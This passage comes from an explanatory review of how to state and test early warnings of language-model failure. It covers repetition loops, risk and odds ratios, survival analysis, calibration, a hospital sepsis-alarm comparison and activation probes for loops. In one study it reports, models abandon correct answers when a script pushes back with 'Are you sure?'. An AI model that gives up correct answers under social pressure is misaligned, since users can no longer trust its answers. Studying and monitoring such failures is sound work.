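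Sampling every 16 tokens can also blur a real fork. In Bigelow and colleagues' tests with 30 continuations per position, the error near forks rose from 0.067 with cuts every four tokens to 0.159 with cuts every sixteen. (The error here is half the sum of the differences between the estimated and reference shares of each answer.)

Better resolution takes a lot of computation. A 600-token response, the longest that Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues allowed, needs 39 cuts and 624 continuations at their settings. Bigelow and colleagues generated 1.77 billion tokens for their 100 questions, or about nine million per question for each model. They reduced the sampling needed by detecting the forks statistically and pooling the counts between them. When they cut every four tokens, this made 30 continuations per position about as informative as 100, though pooling did slightly worse than the raw counts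 at the largest forks.

### Repetition loops that cannot end

The clearest case in which failure is nearly certain is a repetition loop that is well under way. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) shows that the loop's chance of continuing can be calculated without resampling. The tokens needed to continue the loop are known in advance, so the chance that it continues is the product of their probabilities. If the repeated phrase has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.999, the loop has a 14% chance of lasting another 100 repetitions. If each token has a probability of 0.9999, the chance is 82%.

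A top-p cut-off can make a loop inescapable by removing every candidate except the token that continues the loop. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. They gave eleven open models text in which a phrase already repeated up to 200 times and calculated the probability of each next token. With top-p at 0.9, 71% to 100% of the phrases, depending on the model, were locked throughout the last ten repetitions, while none were locked without a cut-off.

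These states are strictly deterministic. The evidence is a mathematical argument, which measurements confirm. But the certainty depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. The same model with the same activations could leave the loop if the cut-off were removed.

Removing the sampling cut-off may make little difference in practice. Chen and Wang also let models generate freely, using prompts for tables, lists and other structured text. With no cut-off and a temperature of 0.6, 53 of 360 responses from Qwen3-4B looped until they reached the 3,000-token limit, compared with 59 under the usual settings. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 40 and 54. Without the cut-off, a model has a tiny chance of escaping the loop at each repetition, but a response of that length has too few repetitions for this to help much.

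In their experiments, five models produced 1,800 structured responses under DRY, a common penalty on repeated text. Of these, 167 contained a loop, defined here as a phrase that repeats at least five times in a row and fills at least 60 tokens. The loop ran to the limit in 150 of the 167 (90%). So even a loop is not a deterministic precursor in general, though a locked loop is.

Whether an alarm during a loop counts as a warning depends on how the failure is defined. De Negri and colleagues count the loop itself as the failure, so an alarm at the fifth repetition detects a failure that has already begun. If the failure is instead that the user gets a cut-off answer, the same alarm comes before the failure and may leave thousands of tokens in which to act. Either definition is reasonable, but researchers who count the loop as the failure can't also call an alarm during the loop an early warning.

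It is also debatable when a loop starts. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model's reasoning becomes circular well before its wording repeats, and presents this as an early warning. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) describe a small model working on a counting problem that first derived the same fact repeatedly in different words, and only later got stuck on one sentence. If the loop starts with the first circular argument, an alarm raised after that point but before the wording repeats is a detection rather than an early warning.

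Pipis and colleagues cut that response just before the final loop and had QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers the small one was trained on, continue it. QwQ-32B made progress and did not get stuck, even under greedy decoding. This is only one example, and the restart came before the failure, but it shows that the loop depended on the model as well as the text.

Circular reasoning without exact repetition is a much weaker sign that the model will fail. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examines responses that return to a step the model has already rejected, and notes that they can still succeed. Such loops occurred in 83% of the failed greedy responses of one model with 1.5 billion parameters. Like the 89% for thinking traps, this figure is the share of failures that contain the loop, so it doesn't show how often responses with the loop fail.

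A model can still succeed after the broad warning states that researchers have tested most, such as a wrong commitment in a mathematical argument or an error in an agent's run. On hard problems, the failure rate after these states is often about 90%, but successes are too common for sampling error to explain. Failure is certain when the sampling settings or the remaining budget make recovery impossible, and by then it has usually begun.

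A narrower state inside the model could still be a deterministic precursor of some failure. The four main resampling studies cut responses at points chosen by position or by errors in the text, so none of them tested a state that a probe had detected in the activations. Such a test would take fairly little compute, because it needs only one cut per response, at the point where the probe raises an alarm. Drawing 20 continuations of 500 tokens after each of 200 alarms would take two million tokens, less than a quarter of what Bigelow and colleagues used for an average question with one model.

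## How should the probability of failure after a warning be stated?

If a model fails in 14 of 20 continuations after an alarm, the estimate of 0.7 is useful only to someone who knows what the researchers counted. In the earlier example of 1,000 agent runs, the warning state appeared in 200 runs, and 60 of those failed. A complete statement might read: "When the state appears in a telephone-support run with no uncorrected error so far, the agent makes one within the next ten steps in 30% of cases if nobody intervenes (95% interval 24% to 36%). The base rate over the same ten steps is 8%."

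The same runs would give a lower percentage if only failures within three steps counted, and a higher one if errors that the agent later corrects also counted. Another model or task could have a different base rate. Researchers who want to predict new failures have to leave out runs that have already failed, since those runs often keep failing. The usual confidence interval is valid only for independent cases, and 200 turns from ten conversations carry much less information than 200 separate runs.

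Medical researchers have more practice at stating predicted risks. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives a 27-item checklist for reporting prediction models. The condition "if nobody intervenes" is the hardest part to get right, because doctors treat the patients who seem most at risk. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four things a predicted risk can mean when treatment may start later.

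Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in 100 runs. Operators intervene in 40 runs, of which 4 still fail, and leave the other 60 alone, of which 30 fail. Ignoring the interventions gives a risk of 34%. Counting each intervention as a failure gives 70%, and counting only failures that happen before anyone intervenes gives 30%. A conditional failure probability is a fourth quantity, the risk if nobody intervened, and these counts don't determine it. It is about 50% if the operators chose runs at random, and higher if they chose the runs that looked worst. According to van Geloven and colleagues, only this risk can inform the decision whether to treat. Researchers who study language models can measure it directly by running the same tasks with interventions switched off, which doctors usually can't do.

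### Risk differences, risk ratios and odds ratios

In the example, the risk of failure is 0.30 with the warning state and 0.025 without it. The risk difference is 0.30 − 0.025 = 0.275, or 27.5 percentage points. The risk ratio is 0.30/0.025 = 12.

The odds of a failure are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, *p*/(1 − *p*). Here the odds are 0.30/0.70 ≈ 0.43 with the state and 0.025/0.975 ≈ 0.026 without it, so the odds ratio is about 16.7. Researchers often report odds ratios because logistic regression, a standard way to relate a yes-or-no outcome to several factors at once, produces them.

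An odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when failures are rare, but can be far larger when they are common. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial of two ways to label a drug's concentration. Of the 14 doctors who used one label, 11 made a dosing error, compared with 3 of the 14 who used the other. The risk ratio is 3.7 and the odds ratio is 13.4. In another case, an odds ratio of 0.6 led a newspaper to report that women and Black patients were 40% less likely to be referred for a heart procedure, when the true figure was 7%.

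### Pendyala's three risk states

The same problem affects Pendyala's study of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which infers its warning states from text rather than activations. A classifier uses the words of each prompt and answer to estimate the probability that the answer fails each of seven criteria, such as relevance, consistency and completeness. The sum of the seven probabilities is the expected number of failed criteria.

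Pendyala then computes three measures of how the conversation has been going:

- how far the average over the last few turns exceeds the average over roughly the last ten;
- how many recent turns in a row were above a threshold;
- how much the worst-affected criterion has deteriorated.

A weighted sum of these gives an instability index, which a clustering algorithm divides into low, intermediate and high risk. Pendyala fixed all the settings before applying them to the test conversations.

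The main dataset has 553 conversations with 3,242 answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each answer as acceptable or as one of nine kinds of failure, including invented facts, contradictions and answers that missed the question. Human reviewers accepted 96% of the labels in random samples. By these labels, 45.7% of the answers failed.

Over a horizon of three turns, the risk of failure was 0.382 after the low state, 0.684 after the intermediate state and 0.892 after the high state. The risk ratio between high and low is

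0.892 / 0.382 ≈ 2.33,

and the odds ratio is

(0.892 / 0.108) / (0.382 / 0.618) ≈ 13.35.

Both figures are Pendyala's, calculated from unrounded risks. A reader who mistook 13.35 for a risk ratio would multiply it by 0.382 and get 5.1, which is too large to be a probability. Because the risk in the low state is 0.382, the risk ratio cannot exceed 1/0.382 ≈ 2.62, the value for a deterministic precursor, where failure always follows the high state. The high state's risk ratio is fairly close to that limit, but in about 11% of high-state cases no failure followed.

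The comparison also leaves out the intermediate state. If the high state is the warning, P(F | not W) covers both the low and intermediate states, so it lies between 0.382 and 0.684. The risk ratio is then between 1.3 and 2.33, depending on how common those two states are. A second method of assigning the states gave risks of 0.437 for the low state, 0.782 for the intermediate state and 0.794 for the high state. This reduces the risk ratio between high and low to 1.82 and the odds ratio to 4.97.

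Pendyala applied the same procedure to three further sets of conversations. The table gives the risk ratios between the high and low states.

| Conversations | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 2.76 | 2.33 or 1.82 | 1.65 | not given |
| Held-out subset | not given | not given | 1.25 | 1.36 |
| Holdout A | 1.70 | not given | 1.55 | 1.49 |
| Holdout B | not significant | not given | not given | 1.27 |

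The significant held-out ratios, including those for the other horizons, range from 1.19 to 1.70. The state is therefore also a leading indicator on new conversations, though a weaker one than the original test suggested. Pendyala chose three turns as the main horizon in advance but gives no held-out ratio for it.

The study's first version, Pendyala's *Temporal Instability Phases Precede Reasoning Failure in Generative Models* (2026), claimed an "up to 58% elevated" probability of failure. This is a risk ratio of 1.58, but it is easily misread as a 58% chance of failure or a rise of 58 percentage points. Without the two risks being compared, readers can't tell whether the probability rose from 10% to 16% or from 60% to 95%.

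Pendyala's second version repeats the claim, but its full text shows that 1.58 was the highest of 11 results for different window lengths, and the lowest was 1.11. Each result compared the top quarter of instability scores with the bottom quarter over the next five turns. The highest came from 542 turns in only 22 conversations. Its 95% interval, 1.30 to 1.92, is probably too narrow because the formula treats the turns as independent. The second version accurately describes the state as a probabilistic leading indicator, not a guaranteed precursor.

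In the current version, Pendyala also fits a model that allows for similarity between turns of the same conversation. A one-unit increase in the measure of consecutive bad turns raises the odds of failure within three turns by about 20% (interval roughly 4% to 37%). This estimate isn't directly comparable with the odds ratio of 13.35, but it makes the association in the same data look much weaker.

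### The missing base rate

If 45.7% of answers fail and failures are independent, three answers in a row will include at least one failure 84% of the time, because 1 − 0.543³ ≈ 0.84. A risk of 0.892 "within three turns" would then be barely above the base rate if the phrase refers to any of the next three answers, but well above the base rate of 45.7% if it refers only to the third.

Pendyala's second version defines the outcome as at least one failure in the next *H* turns, excluding the current one. The current version's wording is similar, but its notation could also mean a failure exactly *H* turns ahead. Its reported risks generally rise as *H* increases, as they should if any failure within those *H* turns counts.

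Under this definition the true base rate is probably below 84%, because failures tend to cluster in the same conversations. Conversations also average only 5.9 answers, so many turns have fewer than three answers after them. Pendyala doesn't report the base rate, and two clues suggest different values. One is a test with shuffled labels, in which PR-AUC, a summary of how often alarms are right across all thresholds, averaged 0.518. PR-AUC roughly equals the base rate when a score contains no information.

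The other clue is that failure followed within three turns of 88.9% of the turns at which the state had just worsened and 69.8% of the other turns. The base rate across all turns must therefore be at least 69.8%. A risk of 89.2% is 1.7 times a base rate of 51.8%, but at most 1.3 times a base rate of 69.8% or more.

The one-turn results for Holdout A contain another inconsistency. The risks after the three states were 0.280, 0.455 and 0.476, so the average over all turns should lie between 0.280 and 0.476, yet 49.2% of all answers in that set failed. The last answer of each conversation has no next answer, and was probably counted as a turn that no failure followed. Holdout A has 84 such answers among its 616. We don't know whether a failure would have followed them, and assuming that none would lowers every risk estimate.

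### First failures or bad conversations

A rule that raises an alarm after every bad answer can predict all later failures in a conversation without ever predicting the first. Suppose half of all conversations consist entirely of bad answers and the other half entirely of good ones. Another bad answer would follow every alarm, and none would follow a good answer, but the first bad answer in a conversation would always come before any alarm.

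Pendyala's index may work partly like this rule. It measures the quality of the current and recent answers, and its criteria overlap with the failure labels. An answer that misses the question is likely to fail the relevance criterion and also to count as a failure. The reported risks also cover conversations with an earlier failure, so they don't distinguish a new failure from the continuation of a bad conversation. Recomputing the three risks using only turns before the first failure would show whether the index predicts new failures.

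Pendyala tests whether instability rises within a conversation. Over 312 failures, the index was 0.072 higher on average in the five turns before the failure than in the five turns before those. The *p*-value was 0.0067, about the lowest possible with the test's 150 random shuffles. This is reasonable evidence that the index reflects more than a constant difference between good and bad conversations. But the five turns before a failure may also contain failures, and two full five-turn windows require ten earlier turns, well above the average length of a conversation.

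Pendyala also argues that the states are lasting phases because they persist for longer than chance would allow. Runs of the low, intermediate and high states lasted 2.27, 3.59 and 3.76 turns on average, compared with a benchmark of 1.5 turns. That benchmark assumes the three states are equally common. If a state occupies a share *p* of turns and turns are independent, its mean run length is

1/(1 − *p*),

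which is 1.5 for a share of one third but 2.5 for a share of 60%. Chance still can't explain all three results. It would require the states to occupy 56%, 72% and 73% of the turns, which adds up to about 200%.

The persistence is real, but the index creates some of it. The averages for neighbouring turns use mostly the same answers, so they would be similar even if the answers were unrelated. In the second version, the correlation between neighbouring scores was 0.746 with windows of 5 and 15 turns, 0.795 with 7 and 20, and 0.847 with 10 and 20. One component of that score is the short-window average minus the long-window average. If the answers were independent, this component alone would have correlations of 0.77, 0.83 and 0.85 for the same windows, so the overlap could account for the whole effect in that version. Pendyala checked by shuffling the scores, but this also removes the effect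 of the overlap, so it can't detect the problem.

### Reversing the conditional

In the example of 1,000 runs, the warning state appeared in 60 of the 80 runs that failed, or 75%. But only 30% of the runs with the state failed. Bayes' theorem connects the two figures:

P(F | W) = P(W | F) × P(F) / P(W) = 0.75 × 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.30.

Lawyers call confusing these two probabilities the prosecutor's fallacy. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, describe a Californian case in which an expert witness put the chance that a random person would match the culprit's description at less than one in 12 million. The lower courts convicted a man who matched it. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968, because a low chance that an innocent person would match does not mean that someone who matches is unlikely to be innocent, since several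 people in a city of millions might fit the description.

Boettiger and Hastings show that researchers who look for early warnings can make a similar mistake. They simulated animal populations that normally return to a stable size but die out if they fall below a critical level. Conditions stayed constant, so populations could collapse only by chance, and 266 of them did. Boettiger and Hastings then checked the period just before each collapse for two popular warning signs, rising variance and a rising correlation between successive measurements. Both signs were more common before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole, even though no gradual change in conditions had caused the collapses.

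This result occurs because a population that dies out by chance has to move away from its usual size quickly, which raises both measures. When a forecaster would have raised the alarm, however, the population was still more likely to recover than to collapse.

A language model that samples its tokens can also fail through an unlucky series of draws. Researchers who examine only failed answers may find that something unusual preceded most of them, even if most answers with the same unusual feature turn out well. Pendyala's comparison of windows before failures has this weakness, because all 312 windows end in a failure. To avoid it, Boettiger and Hastings recommend repeating the experiment and keeping every run.

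### Hazard, and runs that never fail

Survival analysis, a set of methods that medical statisticians use to study the time until death or relapse, handles both earlier failures and unfinished horizons. Its central quantity is the hazard, which is the chance of failing now, given no failure so far. If *T* is the turn of the first failure, the hazard at turn *t* is

*h*(*t*) = P(*T* = *t* | *T* ≥ *t*),

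and the probability of getting past turn *t* without a failure is

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*)).

Suppose 10 of 100 conversations fail at turn 1 and 18 of the remaining 90 fail at turn 2. The hazards are 0.10 and 0.20, so *S*(2) is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. Then suppose 12 users leave before turn 3, and 15 of the remaining 60 conversations fail at that turn. The hazard is 0.25, so *S*(3) is 0.72 × 0.75 = 0.54. Counting the 12 unfinished conversations as surviving turn 3 would give 0.57, and leaving them out from the start would give 0.51. Survival analysis treats these conversations as censored: it counts them for the turns they lasted and then removes them. The method assumes that users don't leave because a failure is near.

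*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied these methods to nine models. After a model answered a question correctly, a script challenged it up to eight times, with prompts such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagree. The study defined failure as the first wrong answer, so earlier failures could not inflate the risk. If a conversation stayed correct through turn eight, it was censored at that turn.

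Their monitor estimates the probability that a conversation which is still correct at turn *t* will fail within the next two turns:

1 − *S*(*t* + 2)/*S*(*t*).

If *S*(3) is 0.8 and *S*(5) is 0.6, this is 0.25. The monitor raises an alarm when the probability passes a threshold.

In a test on 140 conversations, an alarm came before the failure in 76% (about 67) of the 88 that failed, and at some point in 19% (about 10) of the 52 that didn't. The median lead time was two turns. Failure therefore followed about 87% of first alarms, while 33% of conversations without an alarm failed. The base rate was 63%. The risk ratio is 2.6, and the odds ratio is about 13.4, almost the same as in Pendyala's study and in the drug-label trial.

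This is a good leading indicator for these conversations, but the 87% covers failures at any later turn up to the eighth. Li and colleagues do not report how often a failure followed within two turns, which is what the monitor is meant to predict. The monitor's inputs are also measured from text. The most important input is how much each user prompt differs in meaning from the previous one. Since the prompts follow a script, the warnings may partly reflect which challenge comes next.

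In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) used survival analysis on a much larger scale. They ran 84,540 simulations of an experiment in which an agent can claim a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait until the end for a larger one. Claiming early counted as failure, and about one in six agents did so. Agents that waited until the end were censored at step 20.

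Their study shows that the base rate can depend heavily on when the warning comes, although it compares experimental conditions and doesn't test a warning state. About 6% of agents claimed the reward at the first step, while the average hazard over the remaining steps was below 1%. A rule that raised an alarm at the first step of every run would therefore look like a strong indicator, even though it used no information about the agent. A fair test compares agents with and without the warning at the same step. The timing also varied by model, with a nearly flat hazard for Claude 3 Haiku, the highest hazard at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and separate early and late peaks for Llama 3.1 8B.

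Bogdanov and colleagues report their results as odds ratios for the hazard at each step. The odds of claiming the reward were 8.65 times as high for agents told to act as a child as for agents told to act as an adult. If the adult hazard were 0.5% at every step, the child hazard would be about 4.2%. Over 20 steps, the total risks would be 9.5% and 57%, a ratio of only 6. A ratio of hazards therefore can't be quoted as the ratio of risks over a longer horizon.

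A falling hazard also has two possible explanations: individual runs may be getting safer, or many of the riskier runs may already have failed. Suppose an agent attempts 100 hard tasks with a constant hazard of 50% per step and 100 easy ones with a constant hazard of 10%. The combined hazard is 30% at the first step, 24% at the second and 19% at the third. It falls because the hard tasks fail sooner and leave mostly easy ones, even though the hazard of each run stays the same.

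This matters for a dispute about whether agents become more reliable as a task continues. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) modelled their success with a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that hasn't yet failed is always equally likely to fail in the next minute. Under this model, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time. Ord later accepted evidence that the hazard falls. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that comparing results across tasks can't distinguish a hazard that falls within each task from differences between tasks.

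The same difficulty affects one of Li and colleagues' findings. They report that cumulative drift, the total change in meaning over all prompts so far, protects a model against failure, and they suggest that the model adapts. But cumulative drift grows with every turn, so only conversations that have already continued for a while without failure can have much of it. Those conversations may simply have had easier questions.

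### Calibration and the Brier score

A monitor that states probabilities should also be calibrated, meaning that when it gives a probability of 0.3, failures follow about 30% of the time. AUROC doesn't measure this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 and 0.776, but the second model overestimated the risk. If treatment were recommended at a predicted risk of 20%, the first model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the second would select 206.

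The Brier score measures how far the stated probabilities are from what happened. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability of failure and *y* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. Suppose a monitor gives five runs a probability of 0.8, and four of them fail. It gives another five a probability of 0.2, and one fails. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Each group contains four squared errors of 0.04 and one of 0.64, so the Brier score is 0.16.

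Suppose someone treats the warning as a deterministic precursor and states a probability of 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. The ranking doesn't change, so the AUROC stays at 0.80. The Brier score rises to 0.20, because two of the ten forecasts are completely wrong. A constant forecast equal to the base rate of 0.5 would score 0.25.

Forecasting the base rate *b* for every case gives a Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is very low when failures are rare. For the repetition loops in 3.2% of Apertus's responses, this score would be 0.031, even though the forecast can't distinguish one response from another. Hoessly (2025) therefore warns against comparing scores across populations with different base rates in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. A low score also doesn't prove that a forecast is well calibrated.

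Hoessly also notes that a score of exactly zero is more likely to indicate an error than a perfect model, since it requires every forecast to be 0 or 1 and correct. Two of the models that Li and colleagues fitted score 0.000 at turn eight. One possible cause is that the scoring dropped the conversations censored at that turn, which would leave only failures and let a model score perfectly by predicting failure for all of them.

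This makes the study's claim of exceptional calibration doubtful, because the headline score averages all eight turns. The study also measures its improvement against a weak alternative, a standard survival model that scores about 0.45 in the last turns, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 50% every time.

A calibration curve, which plots observed frequencies against stated probabilities, would be more informative than one average. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it. The monitor's test set, with 88 failures and 52 conversations that stayed correct, is too small by that standard.

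## Does the warning come before the failure, or only once it has begun?

A score that only reacts to a failure can look like a prediction of it if researchers pool the scores from before and after the onset. Suppose a score looks the same before the onset as it does in sound responses, and is higher after the onset than it ever is in a sound response. Researchers then compare all tokens from failing responses with all tokens from sound ones. If *a* is the share of tokens in failing responses that come after the onset, the AUROC is

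*a* × 1 + (1 − *a*) × 0.5.

With *a* = 0.8 this is 0.9, even though the score contains no warning. Using only the tokens before the onset would give 0.5. The pooled figure also rises as failures last longer, because *a* gets larger.

### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Hospitals have already had this problem with alarms for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic, a US medical-records software company, sells a model that gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the model's first version on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. The model computed a new score every 20 minutes. For each stay, they took the highest score up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier.

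| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before doctors showed any suspicion | 0.47 | 20% |

Orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test were treated as signs that doctors suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment.

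This doesn't account for the whole drop. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used no orders, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of suspicion. Prediction is harder earlier in a stay, when less is known about the patient. Taking each patient's highest score may also add to the drop, because a longer stay gives more chances of a high score. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours, while the median stay without sepsis was 86 hours. This difference could help explain how an AUROC can fall below 0.5.

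Other evidence on the first version is similar. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined the model's alarms in two emergency departments during 2023 and found a median lead time of 0 minutes.

The second version does much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Across four health systems, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.80 to 0.90 before doctors showed any suspicion of it. Correct alarms came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign of suspicion. Some of this lead may be circular, because staff could see the alarms during the study, and an alarm that prompts a doctor to order a blood culture necessarily comes before the order. Even so, sepsis seems at least partly predictable. The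 first version's pooled figure of 0.87 did not show whether that model could predict it.

### Who decides when the failure began?

How useful a lead time is depends on the onset from which researchers measure it. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset given by Sepsis-3, a standard definition. An alarm three hours before the Sepsis-3 onset would therefore come four hours after the average time at which these clinicians would have started treatment.

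Wong and colleagues used the same definition, which requires both a culture order and antibiotics to count an infection as suspected. Doctors' decisions can therefore affect both the model's inputs and the onset time that researchers judge it against.

In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue that developers who claim to recognise a change earlier than doctors need an independent judgement of when it began. One way to get this is to show reviewers each patient's record as it stood at a series of times, such as 06:00 on the third day after pancreatic surgery. The reviewers don't know what happened next or what the model predicted, and some of the records are from patients who recovered normally. The onset then lies between the last time the reviewers saw no important change and the first time they saw one.

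An alarm at or before the start of that interval is a prediction. An alarm inside it is ambiguous, and one after it detects a change that has already happened, though possibly before the doctors notice it. The proposal has no data of its own, and such reviews would take a lot of staff time, but it prevents the alarm, or the doctors' response to it, from determining the onset.

The equivalent for a language model would be to show reviewers only the text up to a given token. For repetition loops, this would put the onset later than De Negri and colleagues do, because they place it at the first token of the first cycle, when nobody could recognise a loop yet. An alarm during the first cycle is therefore a detection by their rule, but an early warning if the onset is when a reader could first see the repetition. Their rule is stricter and makes every lead time shorter.

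### How the repetition-loop study located the onset

De Negri and colleagues gave 3,630 prompts to three models and collected ten responses per prompt from each model. The prompts covered mathematics, programming, medical questions and following instructions. They kept all ten responses to a prompt in the same split of the data, so no test prompt appeared in training.

A loop counts as a failure only if it lasts until the 4,096-token limit, so only responses that reached the limit needed a label. Claude Sonnet 5 read each of them, decided whether it was looping, and quoted the words where the pattern began. Four human reviewers then checked the 1,024 labelled responses in the test sets. They confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops, depending on the model that wrote them. They kept Claude's starting point for 74% of the confirmed loops from Apertus, 92% from Llama and 87% from Mistral.

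Errors in marking the onset can create false early warnings. In ten Apertus responses, Claude placed the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens later than the reviewer did, so an alarm well inside the loop would have counted as early. The main results use the reviewers' corrections. However, a single reviewer checked each response after seeing Claude's verdict and reasons, which falls short of the independent review that Yang and colleagues recommend.

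The evaluation protocol, PREWARN, has three steps. Researchers set the threshold on one set of responses, here with a 5% limit on false alarms, and run the monitor unchanged on another. They then compare the position of every alarm with the onset, using four main measures:

- the detection rate, which is the share of looping responses that raise an alarm at any point;
- the early-warning rate, which is the share of those alarmed responses in which the first alarm comes before the onset;
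- the lead, which is the median distance between the first alarm and the onset;
- the warning coverage, which is the share of tokens above the threshold in the 256 tokens just before the onset.

The early-warning rate starts from responses that loop, so it doesn't show how often an alarm is right.

### Why a rule based only on length gets an almost perfect AUROC

One trivial monitor in the study raises an alarm if a response reaches token 4,096, the generation limit. Every loop reaches that limit by definition, and nearly every sound response ends earlier, so the monitor's AUROC is at least 0.9988 on all three models. But it can never warn of a loop in advance, because generation has ended by the time it raises the alarm. Its median alarm comes 3,276 tokens after the loop's onset for Apertus, 2,958 for Llama and 3,688 for Mistral.

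Even random scores do well. If every token gets an independent random score, the highest score among two responses of *n* and *m* tokens falls in the first with probability

*n*/(*n* + *m*).

For a loop of 4,096 tokens and a sound response of 500, this is 0.89, which matches the AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.90 that the study reports for random alarms. Length therefore makes the failing cases easier to flag here, whereas it probably made them harder to flag in the sepsis study.

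De Negri and colleagues also showed that AUROC doesn't depend on timing, so the same AUROC is compatible with almost any amount of warning. They took three trained probes and altered the scores within each response, always keeping the highest score so that the AUROC stayed the same. With false alarms allowed in only 1% of sound responses, the original scores gave an early-warning rate between 0.24 and 0.43. Shuffling the scores at random raised the rate to at least 0.95, because high scores from inside the loop moved to the start of the response. Removing every score except the highest cut it to 0.02 or less. Nobody could use the shuffled scores in practice, since they come from text that the model hasn't yet written.

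Researchers who choose a probe by its AUROC may not get the one with the highest warning coverage. On Apertus, a probe's AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer, but its warning coverage was seven times as high at the best layer as at the worst. Ranking 27 probes by AUROC on one set of responses only weakly predicted their ranking by warning coverage on another set, with a rank correlation of 0.33. Ranking them by warning coverage on both sets gave a correlation of 0.94.

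### How early the probes raised the alarm

The main probes, which De Negri and colleagues call frozen probes, use activations from a single layer of the unmodified model, so they add almost no computation to generation. The researchers trained the probes to give high scores from 256 tokens before the onset of a loop until its end, and chose the training method from 26 candidates. The table gives the results with a 5% limit on false alarms. For each model, it includes the best of the "untrained rules", which are simple formulas based on length, repeated words or the model's confidence.

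| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping responses in the test | 116 | 284 | 315 |
| AUROC, frozen probe | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Early-warning rate, frozen probe | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Early-warning rate, best untrained rule | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Early-warning rate, random alarms | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Median first alarm, frozen probe | 172 tokens before the onset | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |

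The frozen probes raised an alarm in at least 99% of the loops. Most of these alarms came before the loop began on Apertus and Llama, but after it had begun on Mistral, where the probe therefore works as a detector rather than an early warning. The three models are similar in size and were probed with the same method, and their AUROCs would hardly have revealed this difference.

Some random alarms will come before a loop starts by luck, which makes them a useful comparison. A random first alarm is about equally likely to fall anywhere in a response, so its early-warning rate depends only on where the loops start. This rate is lowest for Mistral, whose loops start early, at a median of about token 400.

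This comparison understates the probes' advantage. The early-warning rate leaves out responses without an alarm, and random alarms missed about two thirds of the loops. When every loop is counted, random alarms came before the onset in 8% of cases for Apertus, 10% for Llama and 6% for Mistral, while the figures for the probes barely change. By this count, the best untrained rules also gave about three and a half times as many early warnings as random alarms. The study's conclusion that no untrained rule warns much more often than chance therefore depends on leaving out the missed loops. The best of these rules measure how repetitive the response has been over the last thousand tokens or more, which suggests that some loops come after text that is already repetitive.

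The results also depend heavily on how many false alarms an operator will accept. With a 1% limit, the frozen probes' early-warning rates fall to 0.43 for Apertus, 0.18 for Llama and 0.08 for Mistral. With a 10% limit, they rise to 0.75, 0.72 and 0.38. Even then, the median alarm on Mistral comes 57 tokens after the onset.

*Circular Reasoning*, which also tried to detect loops from activations, reported much longer lead times of 1,306 to 1,872 tokens. But a lead time means little without its false-positive rate, and according to De Negri and colleagues, the rates here were 24% to 34%. They also say the paper used greedy decoding on test sets with as many loops as sound responses.

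### Training the model to make the warning easier to read

De Negri and colleagues also tested adapted probes, for which they trained small additions to the layers below the probe to make the coming loop easier to detect from the activations. The model that generates the text must stay unchanged, so each token must also pass through a second, modified copy of those layers.

At the same layer as the frozen probe, adaptation raised warning coverage from 0.19 to 0.52 on Apertus, from 0.09 to 0.49 on Llama and from 0.03 to 0.15 on Mistral. But early-warning rates rose by only 0.04 to 0.06, because most of the newly flagged tokens were in responses that already had an early alarm.

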